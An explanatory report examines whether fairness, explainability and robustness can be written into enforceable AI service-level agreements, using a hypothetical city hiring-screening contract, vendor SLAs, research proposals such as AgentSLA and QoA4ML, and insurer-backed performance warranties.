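# Can fairness, explainability and robustness be written into enforceable service-level agreements?

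## Service-level agreements and the three properties

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract in which a supplier promises a measured level of service. It sets out the targets, how they are measured and what the supplier owes if it misses them. Cloud computing companies commonly offer SLAs, and the standard promise is uptime, the share of time the service works. Buyers of artificial intelligence, especially public bodies, want the same kind of promise about how a system treats different people (fairness), whether anyone can account for its decisions (explainability) and how it copes with conditions its makers did not expect (robustness). Whether an SLA can cover these properties depends largely on why SLAs work for uptime.

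Suppose a city pays $100,000 a month for a cloud service that reads job applications and shortlists candidates. Each month 5,500 people apply, 500 of them from a smaller group. If the supplier misses an objective, the city gets a 10% credit, or $10,000, off that month's fee. The contract already has a line on uptime, and the city wants to add one each for fairness, explainability and robustness.

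### How an SLA is built

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, separates three ideas that people lump together as "SLA". A service-level indicator is the quantity measured, a service-level objective is the value that quantity has to reach, and a service-level agreement attaches consequences to the objective. By the chapter's test, there is an objective but no agreement if nothing explicit happens when the supplier misses the objective.

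A working clause needs a few more parts. The International Organization for Standardization gives a sample in the second part of ISO/IEC 19086, its standard for cloud SLAs. The clause from ISO (2018) breaks down like this:

| Part | What it settles | In the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity to measure | Share of time the service is available |
| Objective | The threshold | 99.9% |
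| Measurement period | The stretch of time that counts | One billing cycle |
| Measuring party | Who takes the readings | A third party for download speed; otherwise unstated |
| Exclusions | What does not count | Scheduled maintenance, with five business days' notice and at most one hour in any seven days |
| Service credit | What the supplier owes | A credit of unstated size |

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% uptime target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. The city's supplier owes nothing if it is down for 43 minutes, but $10,000 if it is down for 44. Each additional nine in the target cuts the allowed downtime by a factor of ten, from 7.2 hours a month at 99% to a little over four minutes at 99.99%.

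The exclusions can matter more than the availability percentage. A supplier allowed one hour of maintenance in any seven days could use it on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 and be down for five hours in the month without using any of its 43.2-minute downtime allowance. Tables that convert availability percentages into downtime usually omit these exclusions. The table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), for example, assumes no planned downtime.

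The definition of "down" can also be flawed. Under the sample clause, server errors count only if they occur in two or more consecutive one-minute intervals. A service that returned errors every other minute would score 100% on this test, although the clause's separate download-speed test might catch the problem. ISO warns that some real definitions have this fault and that others let the provider decide the result at its sole discretion.

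An agreement can measure availability by time or by requests, and the results can differ widely. Suppose 550 of the city's 5,500 applications arrive, evenly spread, in the last hour before a deadline, and the service is down for 43 minutes of that hour. The supplier has still met its 99.9% target if availability is measured by time. But about 394 applications have failed, and if nobody tries again, the month's availability measured by requests is just under 93%. Google's *Embracing Risk* calls the time-based measure "usually not meaningful" for Google's own services, because they run worldwide and some part of them is nearly always up. A local service with deadlines has a different reason to count requests, which is that many applications may arrive just before a deadline.

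ISO expects both sides to monitor the service, with the provider supplying tools or data. In most cases, though, the customer monitors for itself and claims the remedy, so someone at the city has to notice the outage and ask for the money.

### Why uptime suits the form

Uptime fits this structure for four reasons, and they make a reasonable test for anything else a buyer wants to add.

1. It is cheap to measure. A script that sends the service one request a minute makes 43,200 requests in a 30-day month, which costs next to nothing.
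2. Both sides can see it. The city can run that script as easily as the supplier can, or pay an outside monitor to run it, and neither needs access to the supplier's machines. The parties still have to agree where to take the readings, since Google's engineers found that measurements at the server can miss faults that show up only in the user's browser.
3. It needs no judgement. Once the parties have a definition, a minute counts as down or it doesn't. Without an objective way to measure, the same engineers write, "disagreements will arise".
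4. It is largely in the supplier's control. The supplier runs the servers and can pay for spare ones. Google's counter-example is the number of requests per second, which depends on what users want, so an operator can't really set an objective for it.

The fourth condition may be hard to meet for fairness, explainability and robustness, which all look more like correctness than like uptime. Google's engineers think every system should track correctness, meaning whether it returned the right answer, but they say the people who keep the service running are usually not responsible for it, because it often depends on the data.

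The third condition holds for uptime only because people have already put a lot of judgement into drafting the terms, and that work isn't finished. In 2012 the European Commission called for model terms for cloud contracts. The result was its *Cloud Service Level Agreement Standardisation Guidelines* (2014), which an industry group drew up. EU Reporter's *New guidelines to help EU businesses use the Cloud* (2014) lists IBM, Microsoft and SAP among the contributors. Neelie Kroes, then a vice-president of the Commission, said cloud suppliers had never before agreed on common guidelines for SLAs.

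The EU's cloud guidelines standardised vocabulary more than substance. In a lawyer's review, *EU Cloud Standardisation Guidelines*, Maughan (2014) found that they included objectives for performance, security, data management and personal data protection, but no thresholds for any of them and no obligation to use them. They also left open whether scheduled maintenance counts as downtime, which Maughan considered the key variable in measuring uptime.

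The guidelines contributed to ISO/IEC 19086. Its first part, ISO (2016), defines concepts and terms, and its second part, from 2018, provides a model for specifying a metric so that two people would measure the same thing. Neither prescribes a set of metrics. ISO's *Best practices for using the cloud service level agreement (SLA) metric model* (2025) still reports significant variations between providers in how they calculate an uptime percentage, because they define downtime differently. Eleven years after the guidelines, a buyer therefore has a good shared vocabulary for uptime but still has to negotiate, or at least read, the definition of downtime.

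Public buyers don't always do that reading well. In *Cloud Computing* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the 24 major agencies had no guidance on cloud SLAs, although GAO had published ten practices for these agreements years before. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the practices include clear performance measures, a time for the agency to confirm the provider's figures, criteria for exceptions, and consequences for missing a target. GAO notes that the Defense Department did add the practices to its acquisition guidebook in 2017, including a call for enforceable consequences such as penalties. A city that can't yet manage an uptime guarantee will struggle with guarantees of fairness, explainability and robustness.

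### What the three properties mean

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the most convenient plain definitions in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The definitions below follow NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), but NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

NIST's concept of fairness covers equality and equity, and addresses harmful bias and discrimination. NIST offers no single standard, because perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application. Bias can arise without prejudice, from an organisation's practices, the wider society, unrepresentative samples, or the way people interpret a system's output. That last source is a problem for the city, because its own recruiters will read the shortlist. NIST also cautions that a system whose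 predictions are roughly balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, so balancing predictions might not be enough to make the city's system fair.

Explainability concerns how a system reached a decision. NIST defines it as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation and distinguishes it from interpretability, which concerns why the system decided as it did and what the output means to the person using it. A rejected applicant who asks the city for reasons mostly wants interpretability, while an engineer looking for a fault probably wants explainability. In a contract, the word "explainability" could cover either. NIST advises tailoring descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill, which suggests that the city would need to specify who the explanation is for.

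Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances. NIST includes uses that nobody anticipated at the start, and asks that a system in an unexpected setting also keep potential harm to people low. For the screening service, the circumstances might be an unfamiliar CV layout, a new kind of job, or applicants who have worked out what the software scores highly. NIST discusses deliberate attacks mostly under a separate heading, security and resilience, but acknowledges that resilience and robustness are related, and a buyer worried about applicants gaming the system will want both.

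Researchers tend to treat robustness as one of the easier properties to measure. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), written at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, classes robustness as a technical principle and algorithmic fairness as a socio-technical one, though it adds that the boundary is often unclear. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 183 publications and reaches a similar view, that tests of robustness may rely on established metrics, while human-centred requirements often need methods that consider ethics, law and culture. This is probably right for robustness against a known list of disturbances, but it is much less clear for NIST's wider definition, which includes unanticipated uses that nobody can list in advance for testing.

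NIST also wants people to use judgement in choosing metrics and exact thresholds for each of its characteristics. That doesn't by itself rule out the city's plan, because uptime agreements also rely on judgement. Somebody had to decide that a minute of server errors counts only if the next minute has errors too. For uptime, the judging stops once the parties have signed. The harder question is whether it can also stop then for the three properties, or whether someone has to judge them afresh each month.

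The cloud standards also cover promises that are hard to express as numbers. ISO (2016) distinguishes the service-level objective, which is quantitative, from a "qualitative objective", whose value is a category or a rank. One example in the 2018 part ranks the consent that a provider obtains for using personal data, from level 0 (none) to level 3 (people explicitly opt in). The city could use a similar ranking for explanations. But ISO notes that qualitative characteristics typically require human interpretation, and its 2016 definition of "remedy" covers only a missed quantitative objective. The 2018 part allows for remedies for either kind. The parties can write their own remedy for a missed rank, but with less help from the standard.

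### Results, efforts and warranties

The city also has to decide whether each line sets an outcome duty or a process duty. An outcome duty requires a stated result, such as an error rate below 5%. A process duty requires stated work, such as testing the system every month and sending the city the report, whatever the results.

Contract law has long made a similar distinction. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, publishes model principles for commercial contracts. Under the text reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. A duty of best efforts only partly matches a process duty, because it leaves the work unspecified, while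 a good process duty lists it. A duty to deliver a test report by the fifth of the month, for example, is as easy to check as uptime.

When a contract leaves it unclear which duty the supplier took on, the next article of the principles, also on UNILEX, gives factors to weigh, including the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. For uptime, these factors suggest a duty to achieve a result, because the risk is familiar and the city has little influence over the supplier's servers. They weigh against such a duty for the fairness of a shortlist, because the city writes the job advertisement and chooses where to post it, which helps to determine who applies. Clear wording could still create a duty to achieve a fair result, but the fourth condition would give a supplier good reason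 to resist it.

An outcome duty for an AI system will also nearly always concern a rate. Levene and colleagues point out that a wrong output from an ordinary sorting program means the code has a bug, whereas an AI system's accuracy is the proportion of its decisions that are correct. Wrongly rejecting one qualified applicant is therefore not in itself a breach. Under a 5% ceiling on errors, the supplier could make the wrong decision on 274 of the month's 5,500 applicants and still comply.

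A warranty, by contrast, is a contractual promise that something is or will be so, and breaching it normally gives the buyer a claim for damages. ISO treats the SLA as one part of the wider service agreement, so warranties can sit elsewhere in the same document, and the same promise can have a different legal effect depending on where the drafter puts it. Suppose the supplier promises that its shortlists will meet some fairness standard. If this is an SLA term, a miss in March gives the city a $10,000 credit against the March fee, and the city doesn't have to prove any loss. If it is a warranty, the city can claim its actual loss, which might be far more than $10,000, but it normally has to prove that loss. A contract can contain both, unless it makes the credit the sole remedy.

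### IBM's supplier's declarations

The idea of connecting all three properties to an SLA dates back to at least 2018, when Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research proposed a standard document for AI services in *FactSheets*. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself. A FactSheet would report an AI service's intended use, performance, fairness, explainability, robustness to changing data and to attack, and the history of its data and models. The supplier would issue a new version whenever the service changed, and could add test results but never remove them.

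Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers who test their own services should not choose the metrics and test conditions, because they may choose conditions that make the service look good. They hoped that precise public specifications would let customers reproduce the results without paying for a third party. They expected independent certification to follow only for some uses, including public-sector applications such as the city's service.

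The team acknowledged that a FactSheet can't stop a customer from misusing a service, but said it "can form the basis of service level agreements". They did not write such an agreement, and they were cautious about what one could contain. They said that fairness metrics have no fixed thresholds that apply in every context, and that interpretability had no satisfactory quantitative definition and might never get one. They also knew of no standard way to test how a model's performance holds up as its data changes. A FactSheet also attaches no consequence to a bad result. It is a set of indicators by Google's test, and the city would still have to negotiate the objectives and the credit.

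## Sellers who guarantee the service but not its output

The largest AI providers sign service-level agreements. They promise that a model will be available, and sometimes that it will respond quickly, but not that its answers will be correct or fair. This affects the city even if it never deals with these providers, because a company that sells applicant screening may well build its product on one of their models. If that company promises the city more than the provider promised it, the company bears the risk of the additional promises.

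### What the five main providers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic develop models and sell access to them, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access through their cloud businesses. Promises about speed count tokens, the pieces of text (often a short word each) that a model writes one after another. The standard offers, from OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the online services SLA of Microsoft (2025), Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), compare like this:

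| Provider | Uptime | Speed | Credit, as a share of the monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% on reserved capacity | 99% above 50 to 100 tokens a second, depending on the model | Some enterprise contracts give credits for missed speed targets |
| Anthropic | Best effort; a 99.5% target for holders of older commitments | No figure | No scale |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | 99% of minutes at the model's target speed, on reserved capacity | 10% below 99.9% uptime, 25% below 99%; 10% for missed speed |
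| Google | 99.5%, or 95% for some short-lived models | 99% of five-minute intervals at the target speed, on reserved capacity, for Gemini 2.5 models | 10% below 99.5% uptime, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95%; a similar scale for speed |
| Amazon | 99.9% | None | 10% below 99.9% uptime, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% |

OpenAI's 99.9% commitment covers customers who pay in advance for capacity on one fixed version of a model. For other customers, OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* still said in mid-2026 that the company "will be publishing SLAs". Anthropic no longer sells the commitments that carry its 99.5% target, and by Google's test that target is only an objective. Amazon owes a credit whenever it misses 99.9%, although it promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach that figure, which is worded like a duty of process.

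The same model can come with different uptime guarantees, depending on who runs the servers. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Bedrock (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025), and a Bedrock customer can claim credits if uptime falls below 99.9%. A customer who buys from Anthropic on the standard tier gets best-effort service. This is roughly what one would expect if uptime depends on the servers and correctness on the model.

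Promises about performance also tend to be weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in that mode, although customers using GPT-5.6 and earlier may have one. Anthropic's 99.5% target excludes many of its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Google's 95% class, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, is also recent. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, in force in May 2026, set the figure at 99.5% for every model. A plausible reason is that sellers want some operating history before they put a number in a contract. If so, a buyer who wants guarantees about fairness may have to accept an older model.

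### What counts as a failure

The percentages in the table are hard to compare because the providers count failures differently. Suppose the city's service sends one request for each of its 5,500 applications, evenly spaced through a 30-day month, and 275 of the requests (5%) fail at scattered times.

AWS averages availability over five-minute intervals and treats an interval with no requests as fully available. The month has 8,640 intervals, so uptime is 96.8% and the credit is 25%. Microsoft uses the same method with one-minute intervals. The month has 43,200 of these, most of them without requests, so uptime is 99.4% and the credit is 10%. Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so the city would almost certainly get no credit.

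All three count only failures that produce an error code. A service that rejected all 5,500 applicants without evaluating their applications would have 100% uptime if it responded promptly and in the right format.

The exclusions narrow the promise further. All three sellers exclude causes beyond their reasonable control and faults in the customer's own equipment. Google also excludes requests that use its search engine to ground an answer. Two other exclusions would cause trouble in a robustness clause. Microsoft excludes problems that result from "faulty input", and a CV-screening supplier that used the same wording could argue that any unusual CV was faulty. Amazon excludes unavailability caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly, which is close to an explicit exclusion for lack of robustness.

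Customers who claim a credit also have to prove that the service fell short. Amazon requires request logs and a message with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line. *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for buyers, describes two customers who missed Microsoft's deadline because nobody had gathered the evidence in time. The firm reviewed between 12 and 18 customers' commitments in 2024 and 2025 and found that every incident that did measurable damage involved slow answers while the service was still up. Redress has an interest in telling buyers that the standard terms are not enough, but the finding is believable. It suggests that even for ordinary performance, the main guarantee can cover the wrong risk.

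### Accuracy and retirement

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement does not guarantee that output will be accurate and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same disclaimer in July 2026 and lists a similar one for Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide outputs "as is" and require the customer to warn its own users to check factual claims before relying on them. OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to the last 12 months' fees, which would be $1.2 million in the city's contract.

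OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Anthropic's terms contain no such warranty. If a supplier gave this warranty and also published fairness results in its documentation, as IBM's FactSheets proposal recommends, it might have promised those results.

Any promise about output also depends on the model staying the same. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. But in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, neither of which looks like a specialised variant. Microsoft keeps generally available versions of OpenAI's models for at least 12 months, and existing customers get six more. Anthropic can end the whole agreement on 30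 days' notice.

If the city's contract ran for three years, the supplier would probably have to change the underlying model at least once, and any fairness figures would then need to be measured again. Providers announce these changes, but a buyer may also worry about unannounced ones, which are harder to detect.

### How common these terms are

The available data suggest that the wider market is similar. TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts, supplied figures for Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article published by CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology.

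| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Software services generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The article gives no sample size and describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling", so the difference in liability caps is hard to interpret. If TermScout had picked 50 AI contracts at random, the margin of error on the 88% would be about nine points, which is more than the seven-point gap. Nearly all software sellers cap their liability anyway. The gap on documentation warranties is 25 points, which would exceed the margin of error in a sample of that size, so it is better evidence that AI sellers are more cautious about what their products do.

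### The sellers' reasons

According to Mack, sellers mainly argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. There are also other arguments in the sellers' favor.

A model's accuracy is a rate, so a single error doesn't show that the supplier did anything badly. The customer also controls much of what decides whether an output is good, because it writes the instructions, supplies the data and chooses what to do with the answer. Anthropic's terms accordingly leave the customer to decide where a person should review the output. The same model may summarise emails for one customer and rank job applicants for another, so a general promise of fair output would cover uses the provider doesn't know about.

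An uptime credit can't exceed the month's fee, but damages for biased hiring have no such limit. If 200 rejected applicants each recovered $20,000, the bill would be $4 million, more than three times what the city pays in a year. When many customers use the same model, a single fault can also produce claims from all of them at once, so an insurer can't spread that risk as it spreads the risk of car accidents. A careful seller might reasonably refuse to sign an open-ended promise at any price the city would pay.

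### How well the reasons hold up

Randomness alone doesn't rule out a guarantee, because the same companies already guarantee random quantities. The speed of a single response varies with traffic and chance, so Google Cloud promises that the median speed will reach a target in 99% of five-minute intervals. It can miss the target in 86 intervals of a 30-day month without owing anything, and even in an interval that meets the target, nearly half the responses can be too slow. An error rate over 5,500 applicants is also a statistic that summarizes many individual results.

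Microsoft even guarantees the output of one classifier, its email filter. The SLA that covers its AI models has an appendix that sets credits for two kinds of wrong decision by the filter. Microsoft owes 25% of the fee if the filter catches less than 99% of spam for more than a quarter of the month. It owes the same if the filter wrongly blocks more than one legitimate email in every 250,000 it processes. That second credit rises to 50% if the error rate exceeds one in 10,000, and to the whole fee if it exceeds one in 100.

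The conditions attached to the guarantee made it possible to sign. The customer accepts that classifying spam is "subjective" and that Microsoft will estimate the rates in good faith from evidence the customer sends in. The guarantee therefore still depends on judgement, which the parties have left to the seller. Legitimate email that lands in the junk folder doesn't count as wrongly blocked, although many people would look for it there first. Neither rate covers email that is mostly not in English. A screening supplier that copied this language exclusion would leave out some of the applicants for whom the city most wants a guarantee.

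Microsoft's figures wouldn't suit hiring either. On its scale, one wrongful rejection among 5,500 applicants would be worse than one in 10,000 and cost the supplier $50,000. The parties could agree on a looser scale, but they would still have to find the errors. Someone who finds a blocked email can usually tell at once that it was legitimate, but the city will rarely learn whether an applicant it rejected would have done the job well.

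The customer's control over use is a stronger objection. Providers that promise speed deal with it by excluding requests that the customer has made unusually heavy. Google, for example, excludes prompts above a certain length, which works because anyone can count the tokens in a prompt. The city's influence on its shortlist is much harder to separate. Suppose it advertises a job that requires a licence, which 20% of the 5,000 applicants in the larger group hold and 10% of the 500 in the smaller group. A service that shortlisted exactly the licence holders would pick 1,000 people from the larger group and 50 from the smaller, so it would select the smaller group at half the rate without making a mistake. The licence requirement may be unfair, but the supplier didn't set it. The parties could instead test the service on a fixed set of applications, but then the supplier's promise would cover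 only that set, which may not resemble the applications the city receives.

OpenAI has a good argument that its models have too many uses for it to guarantee their output. The argument is much weaker for the city's supplier, which sells a product for one purpose and can test it for that purpose. This is probably also why Microsoft guarantees its email filter but not the general-purpose models in the same document. A buyer is more likely to get a promise about output from the company that built the screening product than from the one that built the model.

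The sellers' argument about price concerns unlimited damages, but a service credit is limited. If the supplier expected to miss a fairness objective in one month out of twelve, the 10% credit would cost it $10,000 a year, less than 1% of its fees, and it could add that to the price. To do so, it needs a decent estimate of how often it will miss, which it can get by running the service for a few months before the credits start. Insurers have also begun to back some narrower performance guarantees.

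The supplier would still bear the risk of missing a fairness objective alone. Suppose it pays Microsoft $20,000 a month for the underlying model. If an outage takes Microsoft's uptime below 99.9%, but not below 99%, and causes the city's service to miss its own objective, the supplier owes the city $10,000 and can claim $2,000 back from Microsoft. If the shortlist misses a fairness objective, the supplier owes the city the same $10,000 but can claim nothing from Microsoft, even if the fault is in the model.

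## The case for a metric and a threshold for each property

Microsoft's email filter shows that a supplier will sometimes make promises about its software's decisions if the parties first agree on what to count. Several groups of software researchers want to do the same for AI in general. They treat fairness, explainability and robustness as qualities of a service, much like speed, so a buyer can pick a metric for each, set a threshold and put both in the SLA. Insurers already sell guarantees that work in roughly this way.

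### AgentSLA

One detailed proposal, in *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025), is a small computer language for writing SLAs. It is designed for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence and often use other software. Little in the language depends on that independence, so the city could also use it for a simple screening tool.

Jouneaux and Cabot extend ISO/IEC 25010, a standard that sorts software quality into nine main characteristics, to cover AI. They put fairness under reliability, split robustness between reliability and security, and group interpretability, transparency and explainability under a new heading, understandability. Researchers hadn't agreed on such a list before. Two of six earlier models based on the same standard leave out explainability and accountability.

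An agreement in AgentSLA is a set of guarantee terms. Each term has a scope, which names the agent it covers and can point to a description of the model behind it. A qualifying condition states what must be true before the term applies. The objective then compares a metric with a value, and a drafter can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". Jouneaux and Cabot write out one agreement, and this is its only objective:

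```
"BoolExpression": {
  "type": "Comparison",
  "QoSMetric": "AVG TTFT",
  "operator": "LESS",
  "value": 1
}
```

TTFT stands for time to first token, which is how long the user waits for the first piece of an answer. A separate entry defines the metric as an average over the last ten messages, in seconds. The agent therefore has to start answering in less than a second on average. Most parts of an ordinary SLA have a counterpart in the language:

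| Part of an SLA | In AgentSLA | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Metric | Time to first token |
| Objective | Comparison | Average below one second |
| Measurement period | Window | Last ten messages |
| Measuring party | Provider of the metric, with scores for confidence and reputation | "Provider 1", with a confidence of 0.95 |
| Exclusions | Qualifying condition | None |
| Service credit | No counterpart | None |

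The missing credit is a serious gap, because the parties would have to write the consequences somewhere else.

Two features of the language deal with problems that are worse for AI than for ordinary software. One is an uncertainty field for each metric, because a model may respond differently to the same input, which makes the readings noisy. The worked example sets this field to zero, and Jouneaux and Cabot give no rule for applying it. That rule could decide whether the supplier owes a penalty. Suppose the city requires the service to pass 95% of a set of bias tests, and the measured rate is 94% with an uncertainty of two points. If the supplier gets the benefit of the doubt, it owes nothing until the measured rate drops below 93%. If the city gets the benefit of the doubt, the supplier owes $10,000 whenever the measured rate is below 97%.

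The other feature is a drift metric, which compares averages over two windows. In the paper's example, the metric is the average for the last ten seconds minus the average for the ten seconds before. The city might use windows of 5,500 applications, or about a month, and allow the pass rate to fall by at most two points from one window to the next. But a service whose pass rate fell one point a month would never breach this term, and after a year it would pass 83% of the tests instead of 95%. So the city would also need an objective that sets a fixed minimum pass rate.

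Jouneaux and Cabot provide a free program that checks whether an agreement follows the rules of the language but doesn't measure anything. They hope that later tools will read an agreement and set up the monitoring automatically, or even switch to another agent when the first one misses its objectives.

### The metrics it offers

For fairness, AgentSLA lists the share of bias tests that a system passes in LangBiTe, a testing tool that Cabot helped develop. Racism, sexism, ageism, xenophobia, and religious and political bias each have a separate rate. To make one of these rates an objective, a city would replace the response time with the pass rate, reverse the operator and set the value at, say, 0.95.

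The interpretability metrics come from two popular methods for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and its metric is the error in that estimate. LIME approximates the model around a single decision with a simpler model, and its metric compares the two. The robustness metrics include the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, how often changes alter it, and how far an input is from the nearest one that causes a wrong prediction.

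It is debatable whether these numbers measure the right things, and the list also omits the rate at which a service selects people from each group, which is probably what the city would ask for first. Users can't add their own metrics because the checking program rejects any that aren't on the list. Jouneaux and Cabot plan to remove this restriction. They also acknowledge that some qualities in their model, such as creativity and diversity of output, have no precise metric yet.

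AgentSLA describes its quality model as only partially validated, though it was discussed with partners in MOSAICO, a software project. Its one worked objective concerns speed, which Microsoft and Google already guarantee without a special language. AgentSLA therefore shows that a fairness objective can take the same form as an uptime objective, but not yet that two parties would sign it.

### Sample terms, trust levels and AI sessions

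An earlier proposal, *QoA4ML* (Truong and Nguyen, 2021), comes closer to the city's three lines. It divides a contract into common terms, such as availability, and terms specific to machine learning. When one company runs the servers and another builds the model, the server company is mainly responsible for the common terms and the model builder for the machine learning terms. This would suit the city's supplier, which could promise fairness itself and rely on its cloud provider for uptime.

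Their sample fairness term limits the disparity in prediction performance, for example by gender, to 15%, and lets the customer check it periodically on data with known answers. For interpretability, the customer gets a detailed trace that explains a result. For changing data, the service must support ways to detect and handle the change. Only the fairness term has a number. The other two are closer to process duties, because they require the supplier to deliver or do something.

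Even the fairness term needs more drafting. If the service is right about 90% of the larger group, a 15% disparity limit could mean that it must be right about at least 75% of the smaller group (15 points less) or 76.5% (15% less). For the city's 500 applicants from the smaller group, the minimum would be 375 correct decisions under the first reading and 383 under the second. Truong and Nguyen also say there "might not be an absolute fairness guarantee" in a service contract, and they expect fairness and interpretability features to strongly affect speed, accuracy and cost.

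Truong and Nguyen deal with the customer's influence by giving the customer duties too. In their example, a company predicts equipment faults at mobile phone stations with at least 80% accuracy, but the incoming data must also be at least 80% accurate. If it isn't, the provider can refuse service or give no assurance. This is fair when the customer owns the sensors, but the city could hardly promise that 80% of what applicants write in their CVs is true.

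Buyers might prefer not to choose the metrics themselves. *Framework for Trustworthiness* (European Patent Office, 2024), a patent application, describes a system in which the buyer specifies only a level of trust. Software translates that level into requirements for one or more of fairness, explainability and robustness, and passes them to a program that manages the AI. The application is aimed at mobile networks, where a service that helps self-driving cars change lanes would need a very high level of trust and video streaming a very low one. Its example metrics are the Theil index (a measure of inequality) for fairness, "faithfulness" for explainability and "loss sensitivity" for robustness. If a measurement does not meet its requirement, the managing program issues an error notice and may order the model to be retrained.

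This would be convenient, but someone still has to decide which value of the Theil index counts as very high fairness, and the buyer may never see that decision. A patent application also doesn't show that the idea works. Khorsandi, Habibi and colleagues (2024), writing about 6G mobile networks in *Enabling Hexa-X 6G Vision*, are less confident about such measures. They also use thresholds to sort services into trust levels, mainly for security and privacy, but concede that their indicators are "much vaguer" than the classical ones.

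Chraiti and Saimler (2026), in *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service*, set a stricter standard for what can go into a contract. They accept a promise only if measurements at the service boundary, where requests go in and answers come out, could prove it false. Their proposed contract sets six numerical limits, none of which concerns fairness, explainability or robustness. Four cap how long the customer waits, including the delay for the slowest 5% and 1% of requests, and the other two set a minimum share of completed requests and a minimum rate of delivery.

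The same standard applies to the city's three lines. The city could have a number for fairness, because it sees every application and shortlist and can calculate selection rates if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. It could also have a number for some kinds of robustness, which it can test by submitting altered copies of the same CV. It can confirm that an explanation arrived on time, but it usually can't tell from outside whether the explanation describes what the model actually did.

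Chraiti and Saimler add two conditions that any fairness objective would also need. First, each session specifies a model version and allows only the fallbacks that the parties listed in advance, since a hidden switch would make earlier measurements useless as a guide to the service. Second, failures should have identifiable causes. In their design, the promises about computing and the network are valid only together, because otherwise nobody could tell which had caused a delay. Causes are similarly hard to separate in a shortlist when both the model and the city's job advertisement affect who gets through.

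### Guarantees that insurers back

Lawyers and insurers have started to put thresholds for AI into commercial documents. The law firm Wiggin (2025) says parties to higher-risk AI contracts often negotiate thresholds for accuracy or fairness. It adds that service levels often set process duties, such as prompt investigations, instead of guaranteeing outcomes.

The insurers are better evidence, because they lose money if they choose a bad metric. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of machine learning models since 2018 and calls its current products aiSure. Armilla AI, a start-up, sells warranties and liability policies with the backing of other insurers, including underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* and Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*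 describe the main kinds of cover:

| Cover | What triggers payment | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure for a seller's guarantee | The AI misses the guaranteed performance and the customer loses money | No fairness example | Not mentioned |
| aiSure for general liability | A lawsuit over AI decisions | Yes, if the lawsuit alleges discrimination | Not mentioned |
| Armilla's performance warranty | The product misses metrics in the contract | Yes, "bias" is one of its examples | Not mentioned |
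| Armilla's liability policy | Someone claims for harm after the AI underperforms | Not on the list of what it covers | Not mentioned |

Armilla's warranty is the clearest sign that a fairness threshold can carry a financial guarantee. Armilla AI's *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) covers the buyer if the vendor's service doesn't meet the "performance and fairness metrics" in an assessment. The limit is the annual cost of the model, which is $1.2 million for the city. The city would first have to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. An older page from Armilla AI also offers a refund based on metrics that include robustness. One buyer of the warranty, SkyHive, makes workforce planning software, which is fairly close to what the city's supplier does. SkyHive's chief technology officer said the certification and warranty helped highlight the fairness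 of its models, although that is a testimonial on Armilla's own site.

Other cover may be less useful to the city because it insures against a decline in performance. Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), which reproduces a Financial Times report, says that a single mistake wouldn't trigger the liability policy. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Suppose the screening service selects the smaller group at half the rate of the larger one when the policy starts, and still does so a year later. A policy with this kind of trigger wouldn't pay, because nothing has declined. The city would have to reject the initial disparity before it signed.

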